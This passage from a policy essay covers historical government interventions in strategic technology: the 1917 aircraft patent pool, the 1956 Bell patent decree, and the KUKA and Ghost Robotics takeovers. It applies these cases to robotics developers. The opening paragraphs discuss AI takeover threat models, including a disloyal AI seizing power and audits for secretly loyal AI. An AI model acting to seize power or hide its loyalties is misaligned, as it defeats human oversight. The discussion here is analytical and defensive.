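All three checks raise the question of who appoints the people doing the checking. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* suggested that, in a cynical world, politicians would fight the danger by installing their own allies to supervise AI companies. 80,000 Hours similarly warns that stronger government oversight could make a takeover by a company harder but a takeover by officials easier. The usual answer is to divide supervision among bodies that distrust each other, although this is slower.

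Another reader objected to the whole project, arguing that preventing a human takeover might do more harm than good if a human takeover would be a tenth as bad as a takeover by AI that nobody controls, and would end the reckless race that makes an AI takeover likely. Defenders of the report replied that someone who used AI to seize a country would have to trust it without human supervision, which would give a disloyal AI the chance to take power for itself. They accepted that some safeguards against coups might raise the risk of an AI takeover, and that each safeguard needs to be judged separately. Audits are worthwhile on either view, because a test for AI that is secretly loyal to its maker may also find AI that is loyal to nobody.

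## How governments intervened: aircraft patents, Bell Labs and KUKA

Nobody has tried the checks proposed for a robot developer with a large lead, but governments have overridden private owners of strategic technology before. In 1917 the US government pressed aircraft makers into sharing their patents, and in 1956 it made the telephone company AT&T license its existing patents for free. When a Chinese company bought the German robot maker KUKA in 2016, American officials had more influence over the deal than German ones.

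### Sharing the Wright patent

A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention for a limited time, in return for publishing how it works. Orville and Wilbur Wright received one in 1906 for a way to keep an aeroplane level by twisting its wings in opposite directions. They claimed it covered any method of moving the wings' edges in this way, including the hinged flaps their rival Glenn Curtiss used. They sued Curtiss in 1909 and won in 1914 (Bittlingmayer, 1988, *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement*). Curtiss then made a small change to his controls, and the Wright company had to sue again.

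Orville Wright sold the Wright Company in 1915 to investors who merged it into a larger firm, Wright-Martin. On December 18, 1916, Wright-Martin asked every major American aircraft maker for 5 percent of the cost of each aeroplane, with a minimum of $10,000 a year. The military expected to buy thousands of aircraft if the country entered the First World War, and feared that manufacturers would pass the fee on to it.

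*The Patent Pool*, a history from an online Wright brothers museum, reports that officials reacted quickly. On January 13, 1917, Franklin D. Roosevelt, then assistant secretary of the navy, asked a new federal research body, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, to suggest a remedy. On February 5 its leader, Charles Walcott, advised President Woodrow Wilson to obtain the troublesome patents "by purchase or condemnation". Condemnation is the government's power to take private property for public use and pay for it.

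Congress provided that power, and about $1 million, in *An Act Making appropriations for the naval service* (1917), which became law on March 4. The act let the secretaries of war and the navy acquire any basic patent they considered necessary to make aircraft for government or civil use.

The government never had to take a patent. The committee proposed instead that the manufacturers pool their patents, with each licensing its own to all the others. Wright-Martin held out for large royalties but joined in June, as did Curtiss, and both immediately received contracts worth millions of dollars. The Manufacturers Aircraft Association, which ran the pool, was formed on July 24.

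Each member paid $1,000 to join and $200 for every aircraft it built. Of the $200, Wright-Martin received $135, Curtiss $40 and the association $25. When Wright-Martin's payments ended, Curtiss's share would rise to $175. The two companies could each collect until they had received $2 million or their patent expired. Wright-Martin's $135 was about a seventh of the $1,000 per aircraft it had been demanding and sometimes getting. Newspapers still attacked the "aircraft trust", and after the navy secretary again raised the threat of condemnation, the association halved the royalties.

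Members also had to share their future patents, usually without payment. A member who thought an invention deserved a royalty could ask a board of three arbitrators, whose decision no court could review. From 1929 to 1935, members brought 159 patents to the board, which refused payment for 87 and granted it for 51.

The pool excluded engines and instruments and did little to protect a company's aircraft designs. If the government ordered one member's design from another member's factory, the designer received 1 percent of the price, up to $50,000 per model, and the members later dropped this payment. Airframe designs in general had little legal protection until Congress changed the rules in 1926, according to *Spillover Effects of Intellectual Property Protection in the Interwar Aircraft Industry* (Hanlon and Jaworski, 2019).

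### Had patents really blocked the industry?

In the standard account, patent disputes held back American aviation until the government stepped in. A naval chronology on HistoryCentral credits the patent pool with removing "a large obstacle" to expanding production. The United States had certainly fallen behind. The historian Tom Crouch, quoted in Conversable Economist's *After the Wright Brothers Why Did US Mostly Lose the Airplane Market* (2015), writes that every American airman who flew in combat during the war did so in a European-designed aircraft, apart from naval crews in Curtiss flying boats.

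In *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*, Katznelson and Howells (2015) argue that patents were not the cause. In their view, officials invented the story to persuade Congress to allow condemnation of the patents, then used the threat of condemnation to push royalties down. The government was nearly the only large buyer of aircraft, so it gained most from lower royalties.

Their best evidence is Curtiss. He lost the lawsuit, but the Wright side never obtained an order to stop his production, and he built the country's leading aircraft business. He reported sales of $6 million in 1915 and had $11 million in orders by October 1916. According to *The Patent Wars*, from the same online museum, Katznelson and Howells also found that production, investment and patenting were all rising before 1917, that European manufacturers typically paid more than 5 percent for aircraft patents, and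 that the US military was paying 18 percent on machine guns.

Patent Progress' *Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers’ Patent* (2015), a reply on a blog linked to a technology trade group, rejects part of this. Katznelson and Howells had doubted the government's account of the $10,000 demand, but the reply cites a report of the demand in The New York Times of December 19, 1916, which quoted Wright-Martin's president as saying of smaller makers, "If they cannot pay the $10,000, they cannot make good airplanes."

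The article proves that Wright-Martin made the demand, but not that the demand stopped anyone from building aircraft. Roosevelt wrote his letter less than four weeks later, too soon for the demand to have done much damage. The fee would have hurt small companies most. The $10,000 minimum equals 5 percent of $200,000 in sales, so a maker with $50,000 in sales would have paid 20 percent. Curtiss would have paid about $550,000 on his 1916 orders, a large bill but one he could pass on to customers.

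Bittlingmayer adds that some firms were reluctant to take government contracts because they feared lawsuits. A government about to enter a war had reason to worry about that, but it is a much weaker claim than that patents had crippled the industry. Crouch also finds "little solid evidence" that patents had a serious effect.

Katznelson and Howells are less convincing on the harm done by the pool. *How the US government invented and exploited the “patent troll” hold-up myth* (Oxford University Press, 2014) points out that patenting declined and aircraft sales barely grew for a decade afterwards, though it presents the link to the pool as a hypothesis. The end of the war is a more obvious explanation, since military orders collapsed and surplus aircraft came onto the market. The owners of the Wright patent also did not do badly, since they had paid between $250,000 and $500,000 for it and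 the pool eventually paid them the full $2 million.

The aircraft patent pool survived at least four major public investigations before the Justice Department sued in 1972, claiming that automatic sharing gave members less reason to invent. A department official called it "a sort of insurance arrangement against being out innovated by others". Members abandoned the pool in a 1975 settlement. Bittlingmayer doubts that it did much harm. Only 121 of the 1,548 new aerospace patents from 1968 to 1972 belonged to the pool. The aircraft makers also competed fiercely. Douglas built 93 percent of the aircraft in US airline fleets in 1944 but 27 percent in 1965.

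### The decree that opened Bell's patents

The aircraft makers needed each other's patents. AT&T had a monopoly. Its group, the Bell System, owned or controlled 85 percent of the country's local telephone facilities and 98 percent of the long-distance ones. The group's operating companies bought their equipment from its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, which used technology from its research arm, Bell Labs.

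In January 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three competing companies. The case took seven years, largely because the Defense Department wanted to protect AT&T. Bell Labs had worked on radar during the Second World War, and the Bell System ran Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Defense Department helped AT&T get the case frozen. Charles Wilson, the defense secretary, later told the attorney general that separating Western Electric would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation".

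The case ended on January 24, 1956, with a consent decree, a court order whose terms both sides had agreed to. The court heard no testimony and made no findings, as the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey noted in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (1981). AT&T kept Western Electric. In return, it had to license its existing patents royalty-free to almost anyone who applied, and its later ones for a reasonable fee. It also had to stay out of every business except telecommunications.

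The decree freed 7,820 patents, 1.3 percent of all those in force in the United States. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) measured other inventors' use of Bell's patents by counting citations to them, since a new patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on. They matched 4,533 Bell patents with 70,180 others from the same year and technical class that had received the same number of citations before the lawsuit.

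Both groups drew citations at almost the same rate until 1954. From 1955, when a settlement looked likely, other companies began to cite Bell's patents more. The average Bell patent drew about 0.135 citations a year from 1955 to 1960, 17 percent more than the estimated 0.115 without the decree. Small, young firms and individual inventors accounted for most of the increase. Their citations rose 32 percent, while the 6 percent rise among everyone else was too small to distinguish from chance.

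The result is more believable because four companies that gained nothing from the decree did not cite Bell's patents more often after it. General Electric, Westinghouse, RCA and ITT already had agreements to exchange patents with Bell. If Bell's patents had simply been in fashion, these companies should have cited them more too.

Citations capture only patented inventions, so the study cannot measure how many new products or companies followed. Its estimate of the decree's value, up to $5.7 billion in today's money, is an upper bound because it assumes that none of the additional citing inventions would have existed without the decree.

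The rise occurred almost entirely outside telecommunications, in fields such as measuring instruments, audio equipment and cars. The journal version (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) reaches the same conclusion. Bell's telephone companies kept buying from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by other companies, so free patents were of little use to rivals, who had nobody to sell to. The government sued again in 1974, and this time it broke up the Bell System.

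The transistor, which Bell Labs invented in 1947, is the most useful comparison for robotics. Bell feared that the lawsuit would make high prices look like an abuse of its power, so it began licensing the transistor four years before the decree. In April 1952 it taught representatives of 40 companies for nine days and showed them its factory in Pennsylvania. Thirty companies then paid $25,000 each as an advance on royalties. Citations to transistor patents rose 52 percent from 1953, though Watzinger and colleagues warn against taking the size of the effect literally. They saw no further jump in 1956, when licenses became free. Access and teaching seem to have mattered more than price.

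Bell continued its research, though it built on its own patents slightly less and turned towards telecommunications, the only business it could still enter. But regulators allowed Bell a set rate of return, which protected it from much of the cost. A robotics start-up that had to license everything would have no such protection, and its investors might not fund the next model.

### KUKA's guarantees

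The third intervention concerned the ownership of KUKA, an Augsburg company that makes the robot arms that weld and lift in many car factories. In May 2016 Midea, a Chinese household appliance maker that already held 13.5 percent of KUKA, made an offer for the rest that valued the company at about €4.5 billion. Germany's economy minister, Sigmar Gabriel, looked for a European rival bidder and didn't find one. German law let his ministry block the purchase only if it threatened public order or security, and in August the ministry decided against opening a formal review. Midea ended up with almost 95 percent of the shares.

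KUKA had meanwhile negotiated its own protections in an agreement with Midea that ran to the end of 2023. Midea promised to preserve KUKA's sites and jobs, leave its management independent, and keep its intellectual property and customer data separate. The German government was not a party to the agreement and so could not enforce it.

American officials had more leverage because KUKA did business in the United States. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government agencies, can review a foreign purchase of an American business and recommend that the president block it. KUKA's American aerospace unit built assembly systems for aircraft makers, including some for the F-35 fighter. KUKA sold the unit to Advanced Integration Technology, a Texas company. The committee cleared Midea's purchase of KUKA, and Midea completed it in January 2017.

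The American intervention kept only one sensitive unit out of Chinese ownership. The rest of KUKA's technology was left to the guarantees, which held up unevenly. Till Reuter, the chief executive who had negotiated them, left in late 2018, well before his contract ended. Soon afterwards KUKA announced 350 job cuts in Augsburg. It also agreed to build robots with Midea in southern China, which moved production know-how there without any breach of secrecy.

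In 2022, more than a year before the agreement expired, Midea forced out the last small shareholders and took KUKA off the stock exchange. It made new promises about jobs and research in Germany, but only until 2025. The guarantees gave staff and customers several years to adjust, but could not keep the technology German because an owner eventually decides where its company invests.

Germany tightened its rules after the sale. In 2017 it extended the time for a formal review from two months to four. In 2018 it lowered the shareholding that could trigger a review from 25 to 10 percent in the most sensitive sectors. That summer the cabinet was ready to block a Chinese purchase of Leifeld, a maker of metal-forming machines used in aerospace, and the buyer withdrew. In 2021 Germany added robots and artificial intelligence to the sectors in which a buyer from outside the EU must report a stake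 of 20 percent or more.

The new robot entry covers only robots designed for deep water or for the extreme settings on the Western export lists, so it excludes ordinary factory arms. The ministry could still review a purchase of 25 percent or more of a company like KUKA, but the buyer would not necessarily have to report it.

### Ghost Robotics: a friendlier buyer

The sale of Ghost Robotics shows that approval of a foreign takeover depends heavily on the buyer. In December 2023 the South Korean weapons maker LIG Nex1 announced that it would pay $240 million for 60 percent of the Philadelphia company, which sells four-legged robots mainly to military customers. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States cleared the purchase, and LIG Nex1 completed it in July 2024.

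Ghost's products were more sensitive than KUKA's, which were mostly robot arms for car factories. But South Korea is a military ally of the United States, and a Korean owner has good commercial reasons to keep the Pentagon as a customer. The committee keeps its cases confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether it attached conditions to the sale. The sale did not obviously change how customers may use the robots, since Ghost already left that to them.

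| Case | Who could act | What triggered it | Time taken | What it left untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft pool, 1917 | Congress and the armed services | A royalty demand before a war | 7 months from the demand | Engines, instruments and factory skill |
| Bell decree, 1956 | Justice Department and a court | Evidence of monopoly | 7 years from the lawsuit | Bell's hold on the telephone market |
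| KUKA, 2016 | German ministry; US committee and president | A foreign bid | Under 8 months from the offer | Nearly all of KUKA's technology |
| Ghost Robotics, 2023 | US committee and president | A foreign bid | About 7 months from the announcement | How customers use the robots |

### What an order could move today

Patents would be the easiest part of a robot maker's technology to open up. The US government hardly needs an order for its own purchases, because a patent owner cannot stop it from using an invention and can only sue for "reasonable and entire compensation". Payment can be slow. In the U.S. Court of Claims' *Barrett v. United States*, an inventor's executor was still suing over a 1937 aircraft patent that had expired in 1960.

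But a patent pool would do little for American humanoid makers, because patents are not their obvious obstacle. They complain about the price and supply of actuators, and a company with a licence to a gear patent may still be unable to cut thousands of gears accurately and cheaply. The government also lacks the bargaining power it had in 1917. Aircraft makers badly wanted its orders then, whereas most humanoids now go to entertainment, research and commercial customers.

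A robot foundation model's weights and training recordings do not appear in any patent. Courts can order companies to hand over unpublished information, and some have. In one antitrust settlement in the records of the U.S. Department of Justice, two makers of electrical resistance alloys had to give competitors technical help for five years, at capped prices. Judges have been wary of going further, and in 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a lower court could reasonably refuse to make companies supply technical information to every applicant.

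The Bell study hints that technical assistance matters. Foreign companies could use the free patents but received no such assistance, and their citations of the patents rose less. An order covering robots might therefore need to include training courses and factory visits, as Bell offered for the transistor. Bell gave those lessons willingly, under threat of something worse, but a company that resented the order could assign its least helpful engineers to the training.

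Bell's patents were already public, and the decree only let others use them. An order to hand over model weights would release something secret, and a court could not undo that release. The order could limit access to vetted domestic companies, but this would help fewer of the small newcomers that gained most from the Bell decree.

A company whose robots accept only software it has signed could control its market as Bell controlled telephones. If its robots filled most warehouses, free use of its patents would not help a rival that wanted to sell programs or replacement parts for them. The remedy would be to make the company accept other firms' products, as regulators later made Bell connect competitors to its network. Regulators would have to design this requirement carefully, because the signatures also keep out hackers.

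Acting quickly enough is a harder problem. A robot fleet that doubled every year would grow 128-fold during a seven-year lawsuit. The aircraft patent intervention of 1917 took only seven months, but the government then had a war approaching, a credible threat to take the patents, and contracts to offer. A government might also hesitate to use such power against a robot maker its army relied on, as the Defense Department's support for Bell suggests.

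Ownership review is fast enough, but it starts only when somebody tries to buy a company, so it would not affect a developer that grew dominant without being sold. Export licences, such as China's for legged robots, can at least cover know-how whether or not the company is sold.

### Secrecy orders and emergency production

Governments can also order a company to keep an invention secret. An act of October 6, 1917 let U.S. officials withhold a patent in wartime if publishing the invention would be harmful, and later law extended this power to peacetime. The Patent Office now screens applications, and a defence agency can ask it to impose a secrecy order. The order stops the office from granting the patent and bars the inventor from disclosing the invention without permission.

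An inventor can lose control over both keeping an invention secret and disclosing it, as a gun-sight case described in *Patents-Procedure-Applicability of Invention Secrecy Act Where Government Use of Invention is Authorized* shows. At the Air Force's request, the Patent Commissioner issued a secrecy order on a sight that a company was developing. The government then asked the company to share its engineering information with another manufacturer, so that the government would have a second supplier. The company complied, and sued in 1955.

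Secrecy orders would miss much of what matters in robotics because they depend on somebody applying for a patent. A developer that keeps its weights and training methods as trade secrets has no reason to apply. The orders also hinder outside oversight because they keep inventions secret from the public.

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them before others. In a shortage, the US government could use the act to supply the army first with robots, or with the precision gears they need. The foreign investment committee's power to review purchases comes from the same act.

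Other emergency laws have dealt with the price of inventions. During the Second World War, the Royalty Adjustment Act let the government cut pre-war royalty rates on goods made for it to levels that suited wartime volumes, according to another U.S. Supreme Court ruling. Canada let defence manufacturers use patents first and left compensation until later. In *Curtiss-Wright Corporation v. Her Majesty the Queen* (1967), the company formed by the 1929 merger of the Wright and Curtiss businesses sought payment in the Exchequer Court of Canada over patents on flight-training equipment.

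It is unsettled whether the Defense Production Act could force a developer to hand over its weights or retrain a model. The Pentagon proposed using it against Anthropic in February 2026 but chose other measures, so no court had to decide. The act applies only to companies under American jurisdiction, which excludes humanoid robot factories in China.
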